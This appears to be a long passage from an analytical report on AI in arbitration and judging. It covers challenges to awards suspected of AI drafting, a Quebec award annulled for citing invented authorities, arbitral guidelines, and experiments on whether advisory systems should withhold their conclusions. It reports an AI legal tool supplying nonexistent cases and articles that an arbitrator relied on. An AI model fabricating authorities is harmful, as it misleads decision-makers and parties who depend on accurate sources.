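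In April 2025 LaPaglia's lawyer, Morrow (2025), in *Petition to Vacate Arbitration Award*, asked the federal court in San Diego to set the award aside. The evidence, which Reynolds, in *US Court Considered whether to Vacate an Award*, summarizes, was circumstantial:

- The arbitrator had allegedly mentioned using ChatGPT for writing and wanting to finish the award before a trip.
- He produced 29 pages in fifteen days over the holidays.
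- The award contained statements that were not in the record, about the game platform Roblox, cloud partnerships between Sony and Microsoft, and competition from Chinese games.
- A law clerk asked ChatGPT whether a person or an AI had written the Roblox paragraph. According to the petition, quoted by The Volokh Conspiracy, ChatGPT took its awkward phrasing and redundancy as signs of AI.

The first two points prove little. Many people use ChatGPT for some of their writing, and 29 pages in fifteen days is about two pages a day. The ChatGPT test is weaker than it looks, because tired lawyers also write awkward and redundant paragraphs. Suppose ChatGPT attributed to AI 90 of 100 such paragraphs written by a model and 60 of 100 written by a person. Its answer would then have a likelihood ratio of 1.5, which would raise even odds to a probability of only 60 percent. The real ratio is unknown. The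 petition also relied on ChatGPT's judgment while objecting to the use of ChatGPT to decide disputes.

The statements from outside the record are the best evidence, because anyone can check them by comparing the award with the exhibits. If the arbitrator relied on facts about Roblox that neither side had submitted, LaPaglia had no chance to answer them, whether they came from a chatbot, a search engine or the arbitrator's memory.

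LaPaglia relied on the third and fourth grounds in section 10. On the fourth, he argued that the agreement gave authority to "a neutral arbitrator" and that Saydah exceeded his powers by handing the decision to a machine. To win on this ground, he would have had to prove whether Saydah or a machine reasoned through the case. The third ground, misbehavior that harmed a party's rights, required less speculation about AI because it could rest on observable facts. Valve replied that no evidence showed the arbitrator had used AI to decide the case, and that people also make factual errors and write clumsily. LaPaglia seems to have shown good reason to question the arbitrator, but not that ChatGPT decided anything.

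The court never ruled on this. Bloomberg Government's *Robot Arbitrators Spark Conflicts Over AI in Dispute Resolution* reports that the court dismissed the petition in December 2025 for lack of jurisdiction. The Federal Arbitration Act does not by itself give federal courts the power to hear a challenge. Under *Badgerow v. Walters* (2022), they must find that power in the petition itself, not in the underlying dispute, so LaPaglia's antitrust claims did not help him. The parties were from different states, but that did not give the court jurisdiction either, because the amount at stake was below $75,000.

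The dismissal directly affects AI arbitration because low-cost arbitration attracts small claims, and a losing party with a small claim will usually have to go to a state court. State judges may disagree for years before any higher court settles how much an arbitrator may leave to a program.

### The Quebec award with invented authorities

The Quebec Superior Court did reach the question in *Association des ressources intermédiaires d'hébergement du Québec (ARIHQ) v. Santé Québec* (2026). The case arose from a clinic's claim against a health authority for 1,225,000 Canadian dollars in pay. The authority replied that the clinic had missed a 90-day contractual deadline for submitting disputes. The arbitrator, Michel Jeanniot, heard half a day of argument in July 2025 and dismissed the claim in August.

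Mayer Brown's *Canadian Court Annuls Arbitral Award for Delegation to AI* (2026) reports that when the clinic's side checked Jeanniot's citations, nobody could locate an article attributed to Professor Frédéric Bachand, and three court decisions did not exist. Quebec's legal information service confirmed that a cited arbitral award was fictitious. Jeanniot had cited no other legal authority.

On April 22, 2026, Justice Martin Sheehan set the award aside and gave the parties 60 days to choose someone else to decide the case. He rejected the argument that the award violated public policy, because a legal error is not a ground for annulment in Quebec either. He relied on the rule that an arbitrator must follow the proper procedure, which includes making the decision personally. Without expert evidence, he inferred from the invented sources that, on the balance of probabilities, Jeanniot had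 delegated his authority.

Arbitration Matters' *Arbitrator's use of AI in award undermined arbitral process, justified annulment* emphasizes that using AI was not itself the fault. Sheehan compared AI to a law clerk, who may help as long as the arbitrator remains responsible for the reasoning. He indicated that an award might survive "minimal or peripheral" use of AI, but here the invented authorities were central to the reasoning.

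Jeanniot, however, told the trade publication Global Arbitration Review that he had written the award himself and then asked a legal AI tool for additional authorities, "without any intention of altering the substance of the reasoning." If that is true, the program did not decide the case, and the judge's finding of delegation was factually wrong. But even by this account, Jeanniot asked a machine to support a conclusion he had already reached, as 3M's expert did when he asked ChatGPT to show zero fault. The request invited argument, and an award is supposed to record the arbitrator's reasons for his decision rather than support he found for it afterward.

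Awkwardly, the ruling also lets a court annul an award for citing an invented precedent but not for misreading a real one. If Jeanniot had deleted the authorities he couldn't find, the award would have had no legal support, but the evidence of delegation would also have disappeared. An arbitrator who delegates the whole case to a better program that cites real authorities leaves no such evidence. Simson (2026), in *AI Use In Arbitration Faces Red-Line Questions*, asks how anyone could detect excessive reliance on AI when no sources are invented.

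Singapore's highest court faced a similar problem in 2025, with no AI involved. In *DJO v DJP*, it upheld the annulment of an award in which at least 212 of 451 paragraphs came from awards in two related arbitrations. The same arbitrator had presided over all three. The parties could prove the copying because they could compare the texts. Under the association's rules, parties never see the draft, so they cannot make that comparison.

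### Grounds for annulment in England and France

Mayer Brown applies English and French law to the same kind of award. In England, section 68 of the Arbitration Act 1996 lets a party challenge an award for a serious irregularity that caused substantial injustice. An arbitrator who relies on invented authorities without letting the parties respond may have breached the duty of fairness. The challenger must also show that the arbitrator might well have decided differently without the irregularity.

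That last requirement could have changed the result in Quebec. The health authority's defense rested on a contractual deadline, and Jeanniot said he had accepted that defense before the invented sources entered the award. An English judge who believed him might have left the award alone. When the result was right, Sheehan's approach still protects confidence in arbitration, but it puts the winner through a second arbitration that would end the same way, which the English approach avoids.

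Under section 73 of the English Arbitration Act 1996, a party loses any objection that it could have found with reasonable diligence but did not raise. Checking a citation takes minutes, so a party that misses its opponent's invented case during the arbitration may be unable to complain later. The rule can't apply when an invented case first appears in the arbitrator's final award.

France allows only natural persons to serve as arbitrators. A court there could annul an award if a program had in effect replaced the arbitrator, even though a person signed it. It could also annul an award that depended on AI-generated evidence or arguments the parties had no chance to debate. The European Union's AI Act may separately classify such systems as high-risk. The association's service would formally meet the French requirement because a person issues the award, but the French test is who actually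 decided the case. This difference would become important if the association adds cross-border cases, as it said at the launch it expected to do.

Challenges of this kind may become more common. Law360's *3 Int'l Arbitration Trends To Watch* (2026) reports that practitioners link AI to an increase in attempts to set aside awards. Some of these attempts will have good grounds, but others will come from losing parties who searched the award for awkward sentences.

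### What the guidelines require

Arbitration bodies began writing guidelines before these cases. Faegre Drinker (2025) traces them from the Silicon Valley Arbitration and Mediation Center's guidelines of April 2024, through the Stockholm Chamber of Commerce's guide of October 2024, to the association's guidance for its own arbitrators in March 2025. The guidelines are binding only if an agreement or a procedural order adopts them.

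The guidelines all bar arbitrators from delegating the decision, but they differ on disclosure. The Silicon Valley guidelines set no general requirement to disclose AI use and leave disclosure to the circumstances of the case. The Stockholm guide encourages arbitrators to disclose when they use AI to research or interpret the facts or the law. Norton Rose Fulbright's *The Chartered Institute of Arbitrators' new Guideline on the Use of AI* explains that under Ciarb's guideline, disclosure may be necessary when AI affects the evidence or the outcome, or when its use delegates a duty owed to the arbitrators or another party.

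| | Disclosure | The decision | Material from outside the record |
|---|---|---|---|
| Silicon Valley guidelines | Case by case | Arbitrator may not delegate it | Arbitrator must tell the parties first and, where practical, let them comment |
| Ciarb | May be required if AI affects the evidence, the outcome or a duty | Arbitrator may not delegate it | Arbitrator must independently verify what AI supplies |
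| American Arbitration Association rules for AI-led cases | Automatic, since the parties choose the program | Program makes a preliminary decision, human issues the award | Neither may consider it |

The Silicon Valley rule on outside material would have suited LaPaglia best. If the arbitrator had told the parties that he planned to rely on facts about Roblox, LaPaglia could have disputed them before the award, and nobody would have needed to guess who wrote the paragraph. The rule is also easier to enforce than a ban on delegation, because a court can find an outside fact by comparing the award with the record.

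It is less clear whether the AI arbitrator complies with the ban on delegation. In a passage quoted in BCLP's *AI in International Arbitration*, Ciarb warns that an arbitrator who uses AI to analyze the facts may consider only "a limited selection determined by an AI Tool" instead of everything the parties submitted. To address this, the association relies on the parties' check of the summaries and on the human signature. Its arbitrators can rewrite everything, and a guideline can require that they keep this power, but it can't ensure that they use it.

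JAMS, a competing provider, has adopted rules with a similar name, but they govern disputes *about* AI systems, such as a customer's claim that a product failed. Human arbitrators decide those disputes.

### Consent, and a reviewer with a draft in front of him

The best argument for the AI arbitrator is that nobody has to use it. Two construction companies with lawyers and a modest dispute may sensibly prefer a cheap answer in weeks to an expensive one in months. They know that a program will write the draft, whereas LaPaglia and the Quebec clinic did not know who or what would write theirs. If both companies expect to have many such disputes, occasional errors will tend to cancel out.

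A party's consent to an AI arbitrator is weaker evidence that the arrangement is good for that party when the other side wrote the contract. Quinn Emanuel notes that parties may agree to the AI arbitrator in advance, and a company could put that agreement in the standard terms it gives every subcontractor. Under the current rules, a respondent still has to agree after the case begins. That requirement protects smaller firms more than any general promise of human oversight. If the association dropped the requirement, it would lose much of the argument from consent.

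The main drawback of the arrangement is that the reviewer starts from the program's answer. In the anchoring experiment, even an irrelevant figure pulled federal judges' awards toward it. An arbitrator who opens the excavation file sees a far more relevant figure, a draft award of $52,000, along with reasons for it. Moving toward $52,000 is sensible if the draft is good, but the arbitrator may also accept it because the fee does not cover the time it takes to find a reason to change it.

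A biased reviewer can still be useful. Suppose an arbitrator working alone would decide 10 of 100 cases wrongly, and the program's drafts are wrong in 12. If the reviewer corrects five of those drafts and makes one correct draft wrong, eight awards are wrong, two fewer than with the arbitrator alone. If the reviewer corrects only one and makes no new errors, 11 are wrong. A program that is slightly worse than a person can therefore still improve the results if the reviewer catches enough of its mistakes.

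The association could measure this directly by giving its arbitrators finished files with planted errors, such as a misread deadline or a payment counted twice, and reporting how many they caught. It could also publish how often arbitrators change the outcome of a draft. Neither figure is sufficient alone, because a low rate of changes could mean excellent drafts or inattentive reviewers, and the planted errors would help show which.

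Individual parties have no way to find out whether the arbitrator read the draft before signing it. Under the association's rules, they agree not to call the arbitrator or the association's staff as witnesses, and the association decides which case documents are confidential. After the award, they may ask only for corrections of clerical, typographical or calculation errors. A party who suspected that the arbitrator had not read the draft would have a reasonable legal argument, because the agreement promises a human review, but no obvious way to prove the suspicion.

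The rules offer parties one way to limit the risk, which is to agree at the start that the award will be advisory. Neither can then enforce it in court or cite it in another proceeding. This removes most of the danger of a bad draft for two companies that mainly want an outside opinion before negotiating. But the loser can also refuse to pay, so the parties give up the finality that makes a $2,500 arbitration worth more than a $2,500 opinion.

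## Should a system that advises a judge or arbitrator withhold its conclusion?

An arbitrator who opens the AI arbitrator's draft award reads the program's answer before reaching her own. The program could instead set out the evidence on each side without giving a conclusion. American courts once placed a similar limit on human witnesses but later dropped most of it.

### The old ban on ultimate issues

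By the late 1800s several states barred witnesses from giving an opinion on the ultimate issue. Courts feared, as one in Illinois put it in 1873, that jurors would have nothing left to do but record the witness's finding. A doctor could testify that malpractice could have caused a patient's condition, but not that it did. A witness could describe a dead woman's state of mind when she signed her will, but not say whether she had the capacity to make one.

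Rule 704(a) ended the ban on opinions about the ultimate issue in federal courts in 1975. The official note, printed with the Federal Rules of Evidence's *Rule 704. Opinion on Ultimate Issue* (2010), calls the worry about usurping the jury's role "empty rhetoric" and lists the harm the ban had done. Experts who were sure of a cause had to say "might or could," and a judge might then find their testimony too weak to support a verdict. Judges ignored the ban when they needed an opinion on speed, drunkenness or handwriting.

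The drafters still expected judges to exclude opinions that merely tell jurors what result to reach. In their example of a disputed will, an expert may not answer "Did T have capacity to make a will?" but may say whether T understood what he owned, knew who his natural heirs were and could form a rational plan for dividing the property. The second answer is just as damaging to the losing side, but jurors can check each part of it. In the crash case, "Driver A was at fault" is like an answer to the capacity question, while "A would have stopped in time at 40 mph" is a claim jurors can test.

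After John Hinckley shot President Reagan in 1981, experts for both sides told his jury whether he was sane, and the jury found him not guilty by reason of insanity. Congress then partly restored the ban in 1984 with Rule 704(b), which bars expert witnesses in criminal cases from stating an opinion about whether the defendant had a mental state that is an element of the crime or of a defense.

The restored ban has the same weakness as the old one. *Deceptions to the Rule on Ultimate Issue Testimony* recounts an exchange about a mother who kills her child. A psychiatrist said experts should be free to testify that she mistook the child for someone else. Senator Arlen Specter asked whether a finding that she thought she was killing the devil wouldn't also settle whether she intended to kill her child.

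### Most couriers know, but did Delilah Diaz?

In August 2020 Delilah Diaz drove to a border crossing from Mexico with 54 pounds of methamphetamine hidden in her car. She said the car was her boyfriend's and she knew nothing about the drugs. She had met him two or three times and did not know his phone number or where he lived. The main issue at her trial was whether she knew what she was carrying.

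At Diaz's drug trial, prosecutors called Andrew Flood, a Homeland Security agent who had never interviewed her, as an expert on drug trafficking. The trial judge barred him from saying that all couriers know about their cargo but let him say that most do. The jury convicted her, and the U.S. Supreme Court upheld the conviction by six votes to three in *Diaz v. United States* (2024). Justice Thomas reasoned that "all couriers know" is an opinion about Diaz, because she was a courier, while "most couriers know" leaves jurors to decide whether she is like the majority.

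Justice Gorsuch, dissenting, pointed out that Flood could not have testified that Diaz "most likely knew." He saw no real difference between that and testifying that most people exactly like her know. He also asked how the Court would treat an expert who says that 99 percent of couriers know.

That question shows when the distinction matters. Suppose the evidence about one driver, such as her story and her phones, is ten times as probable if she knew as if she did not. For another driver, the evidence is ten times as probable if she did not know. The table combines each driver's evidence with the share of couriers who know.

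| Couriers who know | Chance the first driver knew | Chance the second driver knew |
|---|---|---|
| 60% | 94% | 13% |
| 99% | 99.9% | 91% |

Flood testified that "most" couriers know they are carrying drugs but gave no figure, so "most" could mean 60 percent or 99 percent. If 60 percent know, the jury must still decide each case on the evidence about that driver, but if 99 percent know, even a driver with a good story is probably guilty, and the expert has nearly settled her case without mentioning her.

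He would have struggled to find one, because agents rarely learn for certain what a courier knew. Gorsuch observed that each conviction won with the help of such testimony can be used to support the next expert. Prosecutors had earlier called agents who swore that *all* couriers know what they are carrying, but dropped that claim when faced with too much evidence of couriers who did not.

Thomas's line does separate a rate for a group from a judgment about a person. Flood had not weighed Diaz's story, and saying she "most likely knew" would have suggested that he had. A risk score is also a rate for a group.

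Justice Jackson, who joined the majority, noted that defendants can use such evidence too. For example, an expert may explain that people with schizophrenia as severe as the defendant's often do not understand that their violence is wrong. She relied on cross-examination, closing arguments, the other rules of evidence and careful jury instructions to guard against misuse.

Cross-examination requires a witness, and Rule 704(b) restricts only "an expert witness," so its text would not cover a program's printout that "the driver probably knew" if a technician merely handed it over. The requirements that the redraft of Rule 707 copies from Rule 702 would not fill that gap by themselves. Neither Rule 704(b) nor Rule 707 governs a system that advises a judge privately, because its advice is not evidence in the case. Whether such a system should withhold its conclusion therefore has to be decided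 on the reasons for and against.

### The case for withholding

One reason to withhold the conclusion is that people anchor on an answer once they have seen it. Federal judges anchored on an irrelevant $75,000 threshold. But judges have resisted algorithms more than this would suggest. *Man and Machine*, a 2026 review by Arthur Dyevre and Ahmad Shahvaroughi, finds no sign in the available research that judges use risk scores as a shortcut. It cites a laboratory study in which participants who saw an algorithm's advice changed their predictions in only 7 percent of cases.

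The review covers scores but not systems that draft decisions. A judge who sees "high risk" still has to find the reasons for a sentence and write them down, while an arbitrator given a finished award only has to sign it. The modest effect of scores is therefore weak evidence that drafts are safe.

A second reason is that the system's conclusion rests on only part of the evidence but can appear to account for all of it. A bail algorithm works from recorded facts such as age and past arrests, while a judge may notice remorse or a gang tattoo.

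How much withholding the conclusion helps depends on the judge. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi describe a study in which Angelova, Dobbie and Yang found that some of 62 bail judges beat the algorithm when they had discretion to depart from it. Those judges were more cautious about defendants with aggravating circumstances and violent charges. The weaker judges tended to jail people with out-of-state addresses, though an out-of-state address predicted little. The argument for withholding the conclusion is also much less persuasive in a documents-only arbitration, where the program and the arbitrator have the same file.

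Defenders of withholding also argue that nobody can cross-examine the system. But nobody can cross-examine it about a summary or chronology either, and it would still supply those. The lack of cross-examination is a better reason to let the parties see and answer whatever the judge sees. The AI arbitrator's procedure lets them do this only for the summaries.

The last reason to withhold a conclusion is that only a person can answer for a judgment, and a judge who adopts a finished answer may sign reasons she never worked through. Withholding it forces an accountable person to make the decision. She may still decide badly, and she would be as responsible for a bad decision she reached alone as for one she took from the system.

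### Experiments that hid or delayed the answer

The best evidence on withholding comes from experiments on ordinary people with everyday tasks, most of them from before today's AI systems.

Buçinca and colleagues tested ways of making people think before they accept advice. In *To Trust or to Think* (2021), 199 participants tried to pick the ingredient with the most carbohydrate in pictures of meals, with help from a simulated AI that was right 75 percent of the time. Some participants saw the AI's suggestion and explanation at once. Others had to answer first, wait 30 seconds or click a button to see them. The researchers called these three designs cognitive forcing.

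| | No AI | Suggestion at once | Cognitive forcing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct, all questions | 42% | 56% | 57% |
| Correct when the AI was wrong | 49% | 8% | 27% |
| Followed the AI when it was wrong | n/a | 64% | 48% |

Forcing people to think helped many of them avoid the AI's mistakes but barely changed overall accuracy, as they were also more likely to reject its good advice. The figures imply that when the AI was right, people in the forcing groups were right about 67 percent of the time, against about 72 percent for those who saw the suggestion at once. The three forcing designs did not differ significantly, so the study does not show that answering first works better than waiting.

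In *Do People Engage Cognitively with AI?* (2022), Gajos and Mamykina asked participants which of two meals had more of a nutrient, such as fat. Some participants saw no recommendation, only an explanation like "Avocados are a significant source of fat." These participants achieved 42 percent of the possible improvement over an earlier test question, compared with about 15 percent for participants who had no help.

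They also learned, keeping a gain of 34 percent on a later question without help, compared with 14 percent for people who had been told only whether their answers were right. People who saw a recommendation with its explanation did better at the time but learned no more than that comparison group. People who answered first and then saw both also learned no more than the comparison group.

Learning matters for a judge because she can catch a system's next mistake only if she understands the subject. But the simulated adviser was always right, so these experiments cannot show whether people given only an explanation notice errors. The benefit was also larger for participants who enjoy demanding mental work.

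An explanation for one answer still points toward it. In *Explainable AI is Dead, Long Live Explainable AI!* (2023), Tim Miller proposes that the system offer evidence for and against every hypothesis and leave the choice to the person. He accepts that plain recommendations may be better for decisions at scale.

*From Evidence to Decision* (2024), by Le, Miller and colleagues, tests the idea. The program gives each fact a weight of evidence, which is the logarithm of a likelihood ratio. A positive weight supports a hypothesis and a negative one counts against it. If the hypotheses start out equally likely, the program's own answer is the hypothesis with the largest total weight.

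Suppose an arbitrator in the crash case asks whether A's speeding caused the collision. The skid marks are four times as probable if it did as if it did not, which gives a weight of +0.60 in base-10 logarithms. A weather report of rain is one-fifth as probable if it did, which gives −0.70. The total is −0.10, so from even odds the probability that speeding caused the collision is 44 percent. If a witness convinces the arbitrator that the road had dried, she can remove the weight for rain, and the probability rises to 80 percent. An adviser that printed only "44 percent" would not have shown her which weight to remove.

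The researchers asked 302 people to judge whether houses would sell for a low, medium or high price. They chose the 12 houses so that the model was wrong about six of them.

| | Answer shown, with evidence for it | Answer hidden, evidence for it shown | Answer hidden, evidence on all three prices shown |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agreed with the model when it was wrong | 73.9% | 54.2% | 53.3% |
| Disagreed with the model when it was right | 17.8% | 41.3% | 24.4% |
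| Brier score (lower is better) | 0.290 | 0.295 | 0.267 |

The Brier score rewards confidence in right answers and penalizes confidence in wrong ones. Participants scored best when they saw evidence on all three prices, and they took no longer to use it. This bears on *Diaz* because participants could have worked out the hidden answer with a few additions, yet leaving that last step to them changed what many of them decided.

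Whether withholding the answer helps depends on how often the model is right. When the model was wrong, giving people evidence on all three prices instead of its answer kept them from choosing that wrong answer in 20.6 more cases per hundred. When the model was right, they chose correctly in 6.6 fewer cases per hundred. If those rates held for other models, the gain and the loss would balance when the model was right about 76 percent of the time. The balance point would be lower if some of the people who avoided the model's wrong answer chose the other wrong one. Withholding was better in the experiment, where the model was right half the time, but at those rates it would be worse with a model that was right nine times in ten.

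There is less evidence about professionals. *What Does Explainable AI Mean in Practice?* (2025), a long-term case study in medicine, reports that Miller's approach takes more effort and that decision makers may prefer a simple recommendation. It suggests that the effort can be worthwhile in law and medicine, where someone is accountable and has time to think. The Dane County trial compared giving judges a score and recommendation with giving them neither, so it cannot show how judges would use the evidence without the recommendation.

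### What withholding costs

A system that hides its answer still selects what to show. The report that listed four true facts about driver A and omitted the stop sign would steer an arbitrator toward A's fault without stating a conclusion. She might trust it more because it appears to leave the decision to her. In the house-price experiment, people shown only evidence for the model's hidden answer chose that answer in 54 percent of the cases where it was wrong, compared with the one in three expected from guessing. Some would probably have made the same mistake without help, but the experiment had no group without AI, so the number is unknown.

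A stated conclusion is easier to contest. Gabriel Horcasitas won a new sentencing hearing because Judge Lang had said aloud what he took from the AI video. If a program influences a judge only through how it arranges a chronology, the losing party has nothing definite to appeal. Researchers also need stated conclusions to measure error rates, because there is no agreed way to score a summary for slant.

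Withholding the conclusion also loses accuracy when the system is better than the person. GPT-5 gave the expected answer in every run of the car-accident case, while federal judges did so about half the time. In *Silicon Formalism*, Posner and Saran also report finding no invented material and no logical errors in the model's legal reasoning. At least on that kind of question, a judge would lose by not hearing the system's answer. But the expected answer was open to dispute, and courts mostly decide what happened between the parties, where there is no known correct answer to check against.

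Showing the judge the program's conclusion only after she has made a provisional decision would keep most of the benefit. Suppose an arbitrator records a provisional decision in each of 100 yes-or-no disputes before she opens the program's draft. If she is wrong in 10 cases, the program is wrong in 12 and their errors are unrelated, they will disagree in about 20. Those 20 will include about nine of her ten mistakes, so she knows which files to reread. If hard cases mislead them both, the disagreements will include fewer of her mistakes. If she reads the draft first, many of the disagreements may never appear.

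This arrangement also leaves a record of what the program changed, which the parties could see. But the arbitrator has to work through the whole file herself, and the flat fee for an AI-led arbitration may not cover that work. Cognitive forcing did not raise overall accuracy among the participants choosing ingredients, so an institution would need to test the arrangement on its own cases before relying on it.

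### Rules that reserve the decision to people

The European Union's AI Act regulates systems that advise judges and arbitrators but does not require them to withhold their conclusions. It classifies AI systems as high-risk if they are meant to help a judicial authority research and interpret facts and law or apply the law to a concrete set of facts, or if they are meant for similar use in alternative dispute resolution, which includes arbitration. Providers of high-risk systems must meet duties on documentation, record-keeping and human oversight. According to Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026), an amending law postponed those duties for this category from August 2, 2026 to December 2, 2027.

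The European Commission's *Administration of justice and democratic processes* classifies a program as high-risk if it drafts judgments, or if it picks precedents for the facts of a case and suggests how they apply. A program that builds a chronology from the evidence or finds passages in it falls outside the category, as long as it does not analyze the material or draw conclusions from it.

The boundary therefore depends on whether the system draws a conclusion, as the old ban on opinions about ultimate issues did, and it has a similar weakness. A chronology that leaves out the stop sign draws no conclusion, but the omission could still influence the judge. The Commission addresses part of the problem in its example of court transcripts, accepting that a tool could fall within the category if it summarizes them or selects the key arguments. It does not explain why selecting events for a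 chronology is different.

The law firm Addleshaw Goddard explains that under the European Commission's draft guidelines, a high-risk system must have human involvement, and having it does not take the system out of the high-risk category. So if the American Arbitration Association offered its AI arbitrator for disputes in the European Union, the program would probably count as high-risk even though a person issues every award. The draft dates from May 19, 2026, and SRD Rechtsanwälte's *High-Risk AI under the EU AI Act* notes that even the final version will not be binding. Only the EU's Court of Justice can settle what the Act means.

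England and Wales rely on guidance to judges. The Courts and Tribunals Judiciary's *Artificial Intelligence (AI) Guidance for Judicial Office Holders* (2025) requires any use of AI to be consistent with the judiciary's duty to protect the integrity of the administration of justice. The guidance also covers judges' clerks, legal advisers and support staff. In the Judiciary's announcement, *Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (2025), Lord Justice Birss stressed that judges are personally responsible for everything produced in their name.

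According to Wiggin's *AI and the Judiciary*, the guidance suggests that AI may help with summarizing long texts and with administrative work, but warns against using it for legal research or analysis. That protects judges from invented cases and from adopting an AI's legal reasoning. It protects them less on the facts, because a summary can leave facts out, and a judge can catch the omission only by checking the summary against the file.

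The European Commission's examples come closest to the arrangement in which the judge decides first. A program that compares a judge's finished draft with the case file and points out factual questions the draft has not addressed can be exempt from the high-risk duties, because it only improves work a person has already done. It loses that exemption if it suggests an answer to any of those questions. A court could still use a program that disclosed its conclusion after the judge had recorded hers, but that program would have to meet the high-risk duties.
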